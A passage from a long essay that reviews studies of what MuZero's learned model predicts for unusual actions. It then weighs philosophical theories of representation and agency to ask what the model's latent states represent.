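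So the imagined states held enough information to choose good actions for a while, but that information may not have included the car's position. MountainCar is deterministic, so the starting position and the actions fix the whole drive, and a latent state that encoded only "push left for four more steps, then right" would also pass the test. To tell whether the states encoded position or only a plan like this, we would need to know what the model predicts when the agent does something unusual.

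De Vries and colleagues also tried to bring the imagined and encoded paths closer together by adding a penalty to MuZero's loss. One version penalised the squared distance between each imagined state and the encoding of the real observation. The other trained a decoder to recover the observation from the imagined state. Both sped up learning on MountainCar, but the distance penalty helped more and also produced the agent that managed 200 steps. Neither helped on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and gets frequent rewards. Plain MuZero solved CartPole in only about 75% of cases, so these small agents were much less reliable than the system that mastered Go.

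### Forecasts for actions the agent would not take

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured what MuZero's model predicts for unusual behaviour. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They saved each agent's network at several points in training so they could test a model against policies the agent adopted earlier or later.

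Their measure starts with a fixed sequence of $h$ actions. They carry out the sequence in the real environment and add up the discounted rewards $r$, then run the same actions through the model and add up the predicted rewards $\hat r$. The error is the difference:

$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{k} r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{k}\,\hat r_{t+k}\Big|$$

Suppose a pole stays up for two steps and has fallen by the third, so the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, but the model predicts 1, 1 and 1. With the discount of 0.997 that He and colleagues used for Cart Pole, the error in the discounted total is 0.997², or about 0.994. This calculation doesn't use the value network, so any error comes from the encoder and the dynamics function. To evaluate a policy, He and colleagues average the real and predicted totals over the action sequences the policy would produce, then compare the averages.

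He and colleagues began with the easiest case, the policy each agent followed while collecting its data. The errors were close to zero for one or two steps but grew steadily with the horizon, even though the tests never went beyond the number of steps in the training rollouts (10 for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 for Breakout). The trained models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the agents' own behaviour.

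Next, He and colleagues ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose it. Cart Pole has two actions, so there were 256 sequences from each state. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error tended to be, in all three environments and throughout training. The pattern seemed to become clearer as training went on, which they think may be because the agents' behaviour became less varied, leaving fewer examples of other behaviour in the data.

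A model's errors about foolish actions might not matter much. An agent that predicts a loss of 30 points for an action that would really lose 50 will still avoid it. He and colleagues therefore also tested models on policies worth considering, the ones the same agent adopted later in training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies' rewards to differ much. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger in all three environments, and the general pattern was the same. If an early model undervalues a better policy, searching more deeply with that model will not reveal that the policy is better.

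### How the policy keeps the search on familiar ground

If the model is unreliable for unusual actions, it is surprising that planning with it works at all. He and colleagues attribute much of this success to the policy network's probabilities, which they call the policy prior.

The selection formula in MuZero's search gives the prior a lot of influence. For example, action A might have a prior probability of 0.98 and action B 0.02. If the search keeps finding a value of 0.5 for A on a scale from 0 to 1, and an untried action counts as 0, the search first tries B after about 480 simulations. In Atari it stops after 50, so it would choose A without computing what B leads to. Random noise in the prior during training makes the search more likely to try actions like B, but when an action's prior is small, most simulations still go to other actions.

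To separate the model's contribution from the prior's, He and colleagues ran the search with the trained prior and with a uniform prior, which favours no action. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts inside the model, and repeated all the tests with the real environment in place of the learned model. With the uniform prior, searching with the learned model helped somewhat in Cart Pole, though it did much worse than searching with the real environment, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

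Planning with the trained prior did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, although the improvement was smaller than when planning with the real environment. In Breakout, it never did better than the policy network. He et al. also examined the searches of Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps. The trained prior kept the search closer to the actions the policy network favoured, and the model's errors were smaller along those paths than along the paths a search with a uniform prior explored.

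The random rollouts continued for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, well past the horizons the model was trained on. Some of the failure therefore comes from the length of the rollouts rather than the unfamiliar actions. But the model's errors are also larger for unlikely actions in short sequences, where length is not a problem.

He and colleagues found that MuZero's forecasts are worst for options other than its habitual ones. This is a problem for an agent that is supposed to choose by expected consequences, because deliberation can improve on habit only when it shows that another option is better, and that takes a reasonable forecast for the other option. The prior limits the damage by keeping the search away from such options, but the agent then compares fewer of them. He and colleagues speculate that the model may contribute mainly by giving MuZero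 a more powerful way to represent values and policies, rather than by supporting a wide comparison of possible futures.

These results do not contradict MuZero's success in Go. The Go program searched with its trained prior and value network, and that experiment did not test search without them. He and colleagues also worked at a much smaller scale, with latent states of 8 numbers for Cart Pole and 10 for Lunar Lander. A larger network with far more varied training games might generalise better to unusual moves. They limit their conclusions to MuZero's original loss and say that planners with additional losses may behave differently.

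### Later planners and attempted fixes

TD-MPC2, a planner for simulated robots, has one of these additional losses and predicts the next encoding as well as rewards and values. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found a related problem in its value estimates. TD-MPC2 collects its data by planning, but its value network estimates how well a separate policy network would do. Lin and colleagues ran the policy network for 100 episodes and compared its returns with the estimates. The estimates were too high by 15% for a simple hopping robot, 231% for a trotting dog, 746% for a sliding humanoid and 2,159% for a running humanoid.

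Lin and colleagues illustrate the cause with a small graph that has two endings, one of which the value network overrates. From a starting point on the left, the planner has access to enough of the real rewards to reach the better ending every time. Because it never visits the overrated ending, its data never correct the value network's mistake. When the agent later starts on the right, this mistake leads it to the worse ending. As a remedy, they kept the policy network close to the recorded actions, which improved performance by large margins, particularly on the humanoid tasks.

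Another remedy is to penalise plans whose value is uncertain. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, use several value networks and measure how much their predictions $\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_M$ disagree:

$$u = \text{mean}(\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_M)\times \text{standard deviation}(\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_M)$$

The planner subtracts a small multiple of $u$ as a penalty at each step of an imagined trajectory. The full system outperformed earlier planners on a set of 24 control tasks, but it also optimises actions differently, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the penalty. The penalty makes the agent less likely to act on its forecasts for unfamiliar actions, but doesn't change the forecasts themselves.

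Better forecasts require training data that covers the actions the planner considers, and two papers describe ways to get it. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) carries the model's uncertainty back through the search tree and uses it to send the agent towards poorly known parts of the environment. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead retrains the model on corrected versions of the trajectories that the planner produces.

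Models that predict latent states also have trouble comparing actions. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) tests LeWorldModel and one other model on 10,000 recorded steps from each environment's training data. For each step, it searches for a nearby action that the model predicts would lead closer to the observed next state than the recorded action would. Some of these alternatives did not reproduce the observed result when carried out. A model can therefore predict states well on average and still connect them to the wrong actions.

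Average prediction error may be the wrong thing to measure. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a planner's loss of performance depends on the largest gap between the predicted and true cost of the plans it considers. A model with a tiny average error can therefore plan badly if one of those plans looks much better than it is. In line with this, *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports tests of two models on 256 trajectories in each of four settings, from familiar expert behaviour to random behaviour with changed colours, shapes and backgrounds. Prediction errors were larger in the less familiar settings, but the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

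Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ATM* that a better indicator of planning success is how accurately one can infer the agent's action from the latent states before and after a real step. Using this and related measurements, they could pick the better of two models 98.81% of the time when their success rates differed by more than 5%.

### Averages and gambles

All three environments that He and colleagues used were deterministic. When an action can have several outcomes, MuZero's loss can favor a model that gets the probabilities wrong, as Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*.

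Take option A again, with its even chance of 10 or 0, and suppose that the model is stochastic, meaning that it samples a next state. Training compares the value $V(\hat x)$ of the sampled state with the value $V(x)$ of the real one. Because the two samples are independent, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat x)-V(x))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}V(\hat x)-\mathbb{E}V(x)\big)^2 + \text{Var}\,V(\hat x) + \text{Var}\,V(x)$$

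A model with the correct probabilities has an error of 0 + 25 + 25 = 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 has an error of 0 + 0 + 25 = 25. Minimising the loss therefore favours the second model, which represents the gamble as a certain outcome.

Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several samples from the model and subtracting its estimated variance from the loss. In the example, both models then have an error of 25. The corrected loss no longer favors false certainty, but it doesn't favor the true probabilities either, because both models have the right average.

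The same loss can also distort the value network, even if the model is perfect. When the model samples the outcome worth 10 but the real environment produces the one worth 0, training lowers the value of the good outcome. In the opposite case it raises the value of the bad outcome, until both are close to 5. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the value network separately, on the states that actually occur. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance on three simulated humanoid tasks but made less difference on four tasks with a simulated dog.

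MuZero's original model is deterministic and avoids the variance problem. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, such a model can predict the correct average value one step ahead, even when the environment involves chance. Those conditions ensure that some state is worth exactly the average, so the model can predict the latent encoding of that state, even if the action could not lead to it. For option A, the predicted latent state could encode an unrelated position that happens to be worth 5.

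A penalty like the one de Vries and colleagues used would not necessarily solve this. When outcomes are partly random, minimising the squared distance to the next encoding leads the model to predict the average of the possible encodings. The value of that average encoding equals the average of the possible encodings' values only if value is a linear function of the latent state plus a constant.

### Predictions with no meaning fixed in advance

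MuZero's designers assigned no meaning to its latent states, but they chose its outputs to predict rewards, values and policies. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a learned rule for training agents. Each agent makes some additional predictions whose meaning the designers do not specify. A second network, the meta-network, determines how the agent should update these predictions and its policy.

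The meta-network started out random. Oh and colleagues used it to train a large population of agents in different environments, measured their performance, and adjusted the meta-network to make future agents perform better. They discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on a larger collection of environments. Both rules could then train new agents in environments that were not used to discover them.

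Oh and colleagues found that the extra predictions identified features of events a moderate time ahead. These included upcoming large rewards and the future entropy of the agent's policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. Predictions can therefore come to carry information about the future without anyone choosing what they should be about. But these examples are close to what MuZero already predicts, and neither describes what the environment will look like. A large reward is an event in the environment identified by its score, and policy entropy is a fact about the agent's own behaviour.

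Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, points out that the original analysis of what the predictions mean covered Disco57, not the stronger Disco103. Luo's own tests of Disco103 were about the memory the rule builds up while training an agent. In a simple catching game, the rule worked across reward scales spanning six powers of ten with this memory, but only three when Luo kept resetting the memory to zero.

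Luo also changed how the agent's value predictions were encoded. Three versions scored between 0.997 and 1.000, although they differed in how widely their average prediction was spread over the 601 bins. Agents trained by the same rule can therefore perform almost identically while their internal predictions take different forms. *GREMLIN* (2026) follows DiscoRL's discovery procedure with 32 small agents and 224.8 million steps of experience, compared with roughly 34.2 billion for the best Disco57 rule, so it is now much easier to rerun discovery and check whether the same kinds of prediction emerge.

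## Do the latent states represent anything?

A state that represents something has content, which means it is correct if a certain condition holds and mistaken otherwise. A thermometer reading of 20, for example, is correct if the room is at 20 degrees. Philosophers disagree about what determines this condition, and whether MuZero's latent states represent anything depends on which theory is used.

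Suppose MuZero is playing chess and its search follows a line of three moves. MuZero takes a rook, the opponent recaptures, and MuZero gives check with its queen. Applying the dynamics function $g$ three times produces a latent state, $s^3$. The prediction function $f$ takes this state and computes a value of 0.6 for MuZero, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and gives most of the probability to one reply by the opponent. Call the position that these moves would produce on a real board $B$. If MuZero decides against this line, $B$ never occurs. The state $s^3$ might represent $B$, or only how good MuZero's prospects would be, or nothing.

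### What the state correlates with

Smoke carries information about fire because the two go together, and informational theories explain representation by the same kind of link. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) tests language models against the leading theories of content. It gives the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict version of the informational theory, in which a state carries the information that something is so if, under the right background conditions, the state makes it certain. Looser versions only require the state to make it more probable.

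By either standard, $s^3$ can carry a lot of information. The current position and the three moves determine $B$, and MuZero computes $s^3$ from the same inputs. Unless the networks discard some of this information, anyone who knew the rules and the network's code could work out $B$ from $s^3$. But they could also work out the three moves, and perhaps much of the earlier game. A written list of the moves carries the same information about $B$ without containing anything like a board.

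Goldstein and Levinstein discuss this difficulty for Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or the board. Li and colleagues then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. In principle, a probe could recover the list of moves from that activity and work out the board from the moves. So Li and colleagues also edited the activity that the probes relied on, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. To run the same test on MuZero, researchers would edit $s^3$ until a probe detected an extra defender next to the king, then check whether the value fell and the predicted reply changed. If both happened, the network would be using information about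 the board.

Mistakes are harder for an informational theory to explain. If a state represents whatever it correlates with, a state that occurs in the "wrong" circumstances merely correlates with a wider range of circumstances. Pesonen's *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling* gives this as the reason most philosophers consider purely causal theories insufficient. Dretske's solution was to define a state's content as the information it carries at the end of a learning period, so that later occurrences can be false. But MuZero's correlations are uneven even after training. Jinke He and colleagues found that its forecasts got worse as the actions became less likely. An informational theory would have to treat some of this pattern as content and the rest as error, and the correlations alone don't determine which is which.

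### Whether the states mirror the game

A map represents a region because distances on paper match distances on the ground. On structural theories, internal states likewise represent the world if the relations among them mirror relations among the things they represent. The relevant relations for MuZero are transitions. Let $\phi$ assign a latent state to each chess position. The latent states mirror the game if, for every position $B$ and legal move $a$,

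$$g(\phi(B), a) = \phi(B \text{ after } a).$$

De Vries and colleagues found a mismatch between imagined and encoded states, but this doesn't rule out mirroring, because the assignment $\phi$ doesn't have to be the encoder $h$.

Different orders of moves in chess often lead to the same position, and these transpositions would be a fair test of whether such an assignment exists. If $g$ computed the same latent state for each order, or at least states that behave the same from then on, the states would be tracking the position and not just the list of moves. The mirroring can also be coarse. An agent that merges coffee and tea into a single latent state mirrors a simpler world, in which both doors lead to "a drink worth 1".

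On a structural theory, then, $s^3$ represents $B$ to the extent that the match holds. But matches come in degrees, whereas a representation is supposed to be correct or incorrect. *Anxiety about the internal*, a post on a philosophy blog, makes this objection to a related theory in neuroscience. Suppose that MuZero's transitions match chess in 97% of cases. They might match some slightly different game in 100%. The structure alone doesn't give us a reason to call MuZero a flawed model of chess rather than a perfect model of the other game.

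### What training selected the state to do

MuZero was trained on chess, and according to teleosemantic theories, facts of this kind determine what a state is about. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) explains the idea with frogs. If a pattern of brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies, the same activity in today's frogs has the function of carrying that information, and therefore represents flies. When a frog snaps at a pellet, the activity has failed to perform its function, so the frog has misrepresented the pellet. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a neural network can play the same role as natural selection.

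MuZero's selection process is unusually easy to inspect because its designers wrote it down as a loss function. That loss favoured weights that made $s^3$ yield the right reward, value and policy, so $s^3$ has at least the function of carrying information about the result to expect after the three moves. In Atari, the value target includes the agent's own later estimate, so training also partly selects for agreement between the agent's predictions at different times.

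The philosopher Ruth Millikan's version of the theory emphasises the mechanisms that use a state, which she calls its consumers. In the frog, the consumer is the mechanism that starts a tongue strike in response to the visual state. The content of the state is the condition that normally has to hold for this use to succeed. In MuZero, $s^3$ has two consumers: $f$ computes a value and a policy from it, and $g$ computes what follows each further move. For $f$ to succeed, games continued from $B$ must average about 0.6. But they do so because of where the pieces stand, and a full explanation of why $g$ succeeds over several moves would probably mention the pieces too. The content of $s^3$ could therefore be either the prospects or the position. The frog case has the same problem, because "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" all fit the frog's evolutionary history. Pesonen notes that such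 cases are still difficult for teleosemantics after decades of work.

MuZero can compute latent states past checkmate, where there are no positions for them to represent. These states can still do exactly what training selected them to do, which favours the view that latent states represent prospects rather than positions.

A trained network can also contain information that its loss didn't directly require. Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The networks only had to predict the next symbol, but their internal activity came to reflect how probable each hidden state was, including differences that affected only later symbols. *Doing without etiological functions* suggests a way to count such information as content. It proposes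 that functions come from what people design, deploy and use a system for, and that a component's functions are whatever it does that contributes to that purpose. Roman builders didn't know about the minerals that made their concrete last in seawater, but those minerals still had a function in it. Similarly, if information in $s^3$ about a pinned bishop helps MuZero to win, carrying that information is a function of $s^3$, whether or not the loss required it. This view differs less from the training-based view for MuZero than for a chatbot, because DeepMind both trained MuZero to win games and used it to play them.

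### Good enough for the purpose

Pesonen borrows an account of representation from the philosophy of science to replace the search for a condition that makes a state true. Scientists learn from models even though models leave out much of what they are about and often add things that aren't there. In Pesonen's account, a model represents a target insofar as it lets its user draw useful inferences about that target, and it should be judged by whether it is adequate for the user's purpose.

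This account fits MuZero well. The search uses $s^3$ to infer how the game would go after the three moves, and the inferences are good enough to beat strong opponents. So $s^3$ represents the situation after those moves for the purpose of choosing a move, and it need not be more accurate than that purpose requires.

However, if an agent's only purpose is to collect as much reward as possible, this account implies that the earlier model that put $y$ in place of $x$ is adequate, and that the agent made no mistake even though it got the outcome wrong. The account also needs an explanation of what makes $B$ the target. A scientist can decide what a model is a model of, but MuZero's search only takes numbers from $s^3$. A defender could reply that the agent's interaction with the game determines the target, since MuZero computes its first latent state from the real board and its chosen move changes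 that board.

### Beliefs without inner states

On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system's inner workings matter much less. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) adopts this stance for minimal goals, so that a system has a goal when attributing the goal helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. For example, we can sometimes predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to capture the queen. Similarly, if supposing that MuZero expects to win a rook helps us predict its play, then it has that expectation, whatever $s^3$ is like.

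McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, developed a mathematical version of this idea. In their version, an observer knows how a system would act after any series of inputs. The observer imagines an environment that responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system can't see. If the system's behaviour maximises the probability of at least one success in the imagined environment, the observer may treat the system as believing it is in that environment and aiming for that success.

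McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, although it may be trivial, and most have many. For instance, if an agent picks option A, its behavior is optimal both if we say it expects $x$ or $z$ and if we say it expects $y$ or $z$.

The attributed beliefs can also depend on the goal. Suppose a robot can press two buttons, one after the other, and wants to press the correct one at least once. Each button is equally likely to be correct, and the robot gets no feedback. It presses the left button and then the right one, which guarantees success. The robot learns nothing from the first press, so ordinary updating leaves the probabilities at 50% each and gives no reason to prefer the right button. To explain the second press, the observer can update the attributed belief as if the first press had failed, so that the robot is treated as certain that the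 right button is correct. McGregor and colleagues prove that an update of this kind is always acceptable in the basic version of their framework. They also show how to construct another attribution that fits the same behaviour but updates in the ordinary way, so the behaviour does not determine which beliefs the robot has.

*Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (Shea, 2025) compares accounts based on behaviour with realist accounts, which require real internal representations. Shea calls the property described by behavioural accounts outcome-directedness and the one described by realist accounts goal-directedness. MuZero is clearly outcome-directed, since it reliably wins. Its wins don't show whether it is goal-directed, because that depends on what its internal states represent.

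Shea also argues that an agent needs some coherence among its goals. Someone at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way, or one action will undo another. Accounts based on behaviour already include this requirement, because only a reasonably coherent pattern of behaviour supports an attribution of goals, but realist accounts have to add it. MuZero easily achieves much of this coherence, because its search compares all options on a single scale of value. But that doesn't help to establish what $s^3$ represents, since a search can compare options on a single scale without describing their outcomes.

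Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can measure goals objectively. They consider a definition on which a mouse in a maze is goal-directed towards cheese to the extent that "it is trying to reach the cheese" predicts its behaviour well. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, and a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one searching for cheese. If there is cheese, the mouse might still be after that particular piece, any cheese, relief from hunger or something yellow. Looking inside the mouse might not help, because different systems, or even parts of the same system, could implement the same goal in different ways.

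To illustrate the last point, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about MuZero, because the experiment compared the weights of separately trained networks, which may encode the same thing differently, and didn't examine how any single network uses its internal states. The problem of choosing between "cheese" and "something yellow" is more serious, because it also arises for $s^3$. But MuZero's designers specified the rewards and the other training targets exactly, so at least one candidate for the content of $s^3$ is precise.

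### Doing a representation's job

Most of these theories are about what gives a representation its content. The philosopher William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that we first have to explain what makes something function as a representation at all. He called this the job description challenge, and Ward (2026) sets it out in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. To meet it, we have to show that a state's content is relevant to how the system uses the state. Responding reliably to some condition isn't enough. Ramsey calls states that only do this receptors and compares them to relay switches. The immune system, for example, responds reliably to infections, but we gain nothing by saying that it represents them, because the causal explanation is already complete.

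For states that direct behaviour, Ward adds a counterpart to the receptor called a trigger, which reliably produces one particular behaviour, as a motor neuron makes a muscle contract. A state can also both describe and direct. MuZero's $s^3$ is not a receptor, because it can occur without any position $B$ existing, and it is not a trigger, because its effect depends on the rest of the search tree. A value of 0.6 makes MuZero more likely to choose this line if the alternatives are worth 0.2, and less likely if one of them is worth 0.9.

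Ward discusses two common answers to the challenge. The first is that a representation can occur when the thing it represents is absent. MuZero's imagined states pass this test, since most of the positions they would correspond to never occur. But any intermediate result in a calculation also passes, so the test is too easy here. The second answer is that the system uses a representation as a surrogate, reasoning about it in place of the real thing.

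A comparison with a lookup table shows what a surrogate could contribute. The table could store a value for every line of three moves from the current position, including 0.6 for this one. With about 30 legal moves per turn, there are about 27,000 such lines, and about 729 million lines of six moves. MuZero doesn't need an entry for each, because it computes $s^3$ once and can continue from it with any further move. The first three moves can affect its later predictions only through $s^3$. This explains how the search can evaluate lines it has never encountered, provided $s^3$ preserves what matters about the situation the moves lead to. Describing $s^3$ as a stand-in for that situation therefore adds to the causal explanation, although it leaves open how much of the situation $s^3$ represents.

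### Thin content

A supermarket till that keeps a running total also has a state that represents something. Whatever the customer buys next, the till can add its price to the total and get the right bill. The total represents how much the customer owes so far, but not whether the basket contains bread or wine. If every third bottle of wine is free, the total is no longer enough and the till must also count the bottles, though it still doesn't have to distinguish red wine from white.

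MuZero's latent states are like the state of the second till. They have to preserve whatever will make a difference to later predictions, and may discard the rest. For any series of further actions, $g$ and $f$ compute rewards, policies and values from a latent state $s$. We can collect these in a profile:

$$F_s(a^1,\dots,a^n) = \big(r^1,\dots,r^n;\; \mathbf{p}^0,\dots,\mathbf{p}^n;\; v^0,\dots,v^n\big)$$

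Here $\mathbf{p}^0$ and $v^0$ are the predictions for $s$ itself, and the others are the predictions after each further action. Two latent states with the same profile are interchangeable, because the search would do the same thing with either. This suggests that $s^3$ has thin content, namely that one should expect a result of about 0.6 after these three moves and a particular result after each possible continuation.

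Thin content is also partly about the agent, because the prediction of 0.6 is conditional on MuZero playing the rest of the game. If a beginner took over at $B$, the same position might be worth −0.9.

In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) defend a similar view against radical enactivists, who argue that an action like grasping a leaf in the wind doesn't require representations. The enactivists usually have in mind representations that describe how things are. Rusanen and colleagues reply that the states used in reinforcement learning are representations of another kind, which stand in for the estimated outcomes of actions. They say the success of these representations depends on how much reward the agent gets, not on whether they describe the world correctly. As support, they quote the MuZero paper, which says that the hidden states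 are free to represent the environment in whatever way helps to maximise reward.

But "estimated outcomes" can mean two things. In their main text, Rusanen and colleagues say that a predictive model represents possible future states of the agent's environment. In a note, they say that its function in reinforcement learning is to predict the amount of reward. A model that predicts observations can do both. MuZero's training directly supports only the claim that its model predicts reward, so MuZero is a better example of thin content than of a system that represents possible worlds.

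Rusanen and colleagues also argue that representing an algorithm's formal environment is not the same as representing the physical world. The difference matters for a robot arm, whose formal environment may leave out much of the room, but it matters less in chess, where the game itself is the environment and predicting a win means predicting a real result.

### Wrong state or wrong value?

If $s^3$ represents something more than its value, it should be able to be wrong in some way other than its value being wrong. Suppose that the opponent's bishop can capture the queen that gives check, and that $B$ is worth about −0.8 to MuZero. The prediction of 0.6 is then badly wrong. It may be that $s^3$ kept the information about the bishop and $f$ assigned the wrong value. Or $g$ may have lost that information, so that $s^3$ fits a different position, $B'$, in which there is no bishop and 0.6 is the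 right value.

We can use the rest of the profile to tell these cases apart. If $f$ gives the bishop's capture a probability of 0.9 as the next move, and the states computed after the capture have low values, then the state contains the relevant information and only the first value is wrong, which further search can correct. If three deeper simulations return values of −0.8, −0.9 and −0.7, their average with the original 0.6 is −0.45, and MuZero's search will start to shift to other lines.

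In the other case, $f$ gives the capture almost no probability. Even if the search tries it, $g$ computes later states as if the queen were still on the board. These predictions agree with one another and fit $B'$, so more search with the same model won't expose the mistake. It makes sense to call this an error in the state because a single missing bishop explains many wrong predictions.

A wrong value can come from how $f$ evaluates the state or from the state that $g$ computes. Training doesn't separate these errors, because it might fix the value by changing either one. The errors differ in the pattern of predictions after training, and measuring that difference requires trying several continuations from the same state.

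A mistake might also affect no prediction. In the example with the two doors, suppose a probe labels the agent's latent state "tea", but the agent finds coffee. The drinks are worth the same, so every prediction the agent made was correct, and nothing in MuZero's training or search would mark the state as a mistake. We could call it a mistake based on the probe's label only if the agent used the difference between tea and coffee somewhere, because otherwise the error is in our labels.

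Misrepresentation therefore supports attributing richer content to a latent state than a single value, but not content about differences that affect no prediction. How closely this content describes the world depends on the task. Most differences between chess positions matter in some line of play, so a latent state with a fully accurate profile would nearly determine the position. In the room with two doors, even a perfect profile wouldn't identify the drink. Trained agents' profiles are also imperfect. He and colleagues measured errors in predicted reward, which are misrepresentations of thin content. These errors were largest for unlikely actions, which are the continuations needed to tell many similar positions apart.

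### Acting for reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems which search forward using models of the environment are capable of a form of agency that we can reasonably call action for reasons. As Dung reports the argument, such systems choose actions using representations of the values of states and of the state transition function, which specifies how probable each next state is after each action. They therefore represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and act on those facts.

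The argument assumes a model that represents at least which states of the environment follow which actions. MuZero searches forward, but its training doesn't guarantee that its model represents this. If the model has option A leading to $y$ when A really leads to $x$, then "A leads to $y$" is false, so it can't be a fact that counts in favour of A. Pointing out that $g$ has the form of a transition function doesn't solve this problem. Butlin himself argues in *Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (2022) that something is a model because of what it represents, not how its parts are arranged. Whether MuZero has the kind of model the argument requires therefore depends on the content of its latent states.

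Thin content, such as "After A, a return of 5 is to be expected", could repair the argument. This content is true in the example and counts in favour of A. But a model-free program that has learned a value of 5 for A represents the same fact without any forward search. If representing this fact is enough for acting for reasons, then the model-free program also acts for reasons, and having a model no longer distinguishes programs that do from programs that don't.

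MuZero falls between the two. Suppose one action yields no reward, a second action then yields a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. A model-free program could store a value of 0.9 for the first action. MuZero's rollout also represents that the reward comes at the second step and depends on the second action. If a different second action yields no reward, the rollout can represent that too. These are facts about how actions combine to produce reward, and they can count in favour of the first action even if the latent states describe nothing else. Butlin's conclusion can therefore apply to MuZero in a weaker form. MuZero can act on reasons about which sequences of actions produce reward, provided that its forecasts for those sequences are correct.

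The origin of MuZero's goals is less of a problem for Butlin, who argues in other work that reinforcement learning is the kind of process that gives rise to goals, whereas supervised learning, in which a program learns to match given answers, is not. MuZero's model learns much as a supervised program does, by matching recorded targets, but it is part of an agent that uses reinforcement learning to get better at winning.

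Dung objects that the property Butlin identifies is only goal-directed control, in which a system combines separate representations of what its actions lead to and how valuable those outcomes are. In Dung's account, acting for reasons also requires beliefs, and perhaps the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them. MuZero has nothing in its design for reflecting on its reasons. It may not even have goal-directed control in Dung's sense, because a latent state whose content is a profile of expected rewards does not obviously separate what would happen from how good it would be.

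## Can what the agent believes be separated from what it values?

If MuZero predicts a value of 5 for option A, the option could offer an even chance of 10 or nothing, a certain 5, or a 5% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing. Unlike the walker with the umbrella, an agent that stores only that value does not separately record how likely each outcome is and how good it would be.

Other facts about an agent might still let us separate its beliefs from its values. Decision theorists face the same task when they infer people's credences and utilities from their choices, and they have found that more than one combination often fits.

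### When choices fit several sets of beliefs

In 1971, the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to Leonard Savage, whose theory derives a person's probabilities from choices between bets. Aumann described a man whose wife needs an operation she has an even chance of surviving. The man can bet on her survival or on a fair coin toss, and either bet pays $100 if he wins. He prefers to bet on her survival because the money would mean little to him if she died.

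Suppose the prize is worth 10 to him if she lives and 2 if she dies. Betting on her survival is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. The prize is worth 6 on average, so betting on the coin is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3. A lottery ticket with a 5/6 chance of the prize, whatever happens to her, would be worth 5/6 × 6 = 5, the same as the bet on her survival. An observer who assumes that $100 is worth the same to him either way will conclude that he gives her a 5/6 chance of survival, when he gives her 1/2.

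Utility of this kind is state-dependent. Write $o_s$ for what a person gets in state $s$ and $U(s,o_s)$ for how much it is worth there. For any positive weights $c(s)$,

$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(s,o_s) = \sum_s \big[c(s)P(s)\big]\left[\frac{U(s,o_s)}{c(s)}\right]$$

We can double the probability a person assigns to a state, halve the value of everything in it, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The new probabilities and values rank every bet in the same order as the old ones, so the person's choices will look exactly the same.

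Savage answered that we may describe consequences so that their worth doesn't depend on the state, even if some of the resulting combinations of state and consequence could never occur. His example was being hanged without damage to his health or reputation. This keeps the method working but adds an assumption that the person's choices can't confirm.

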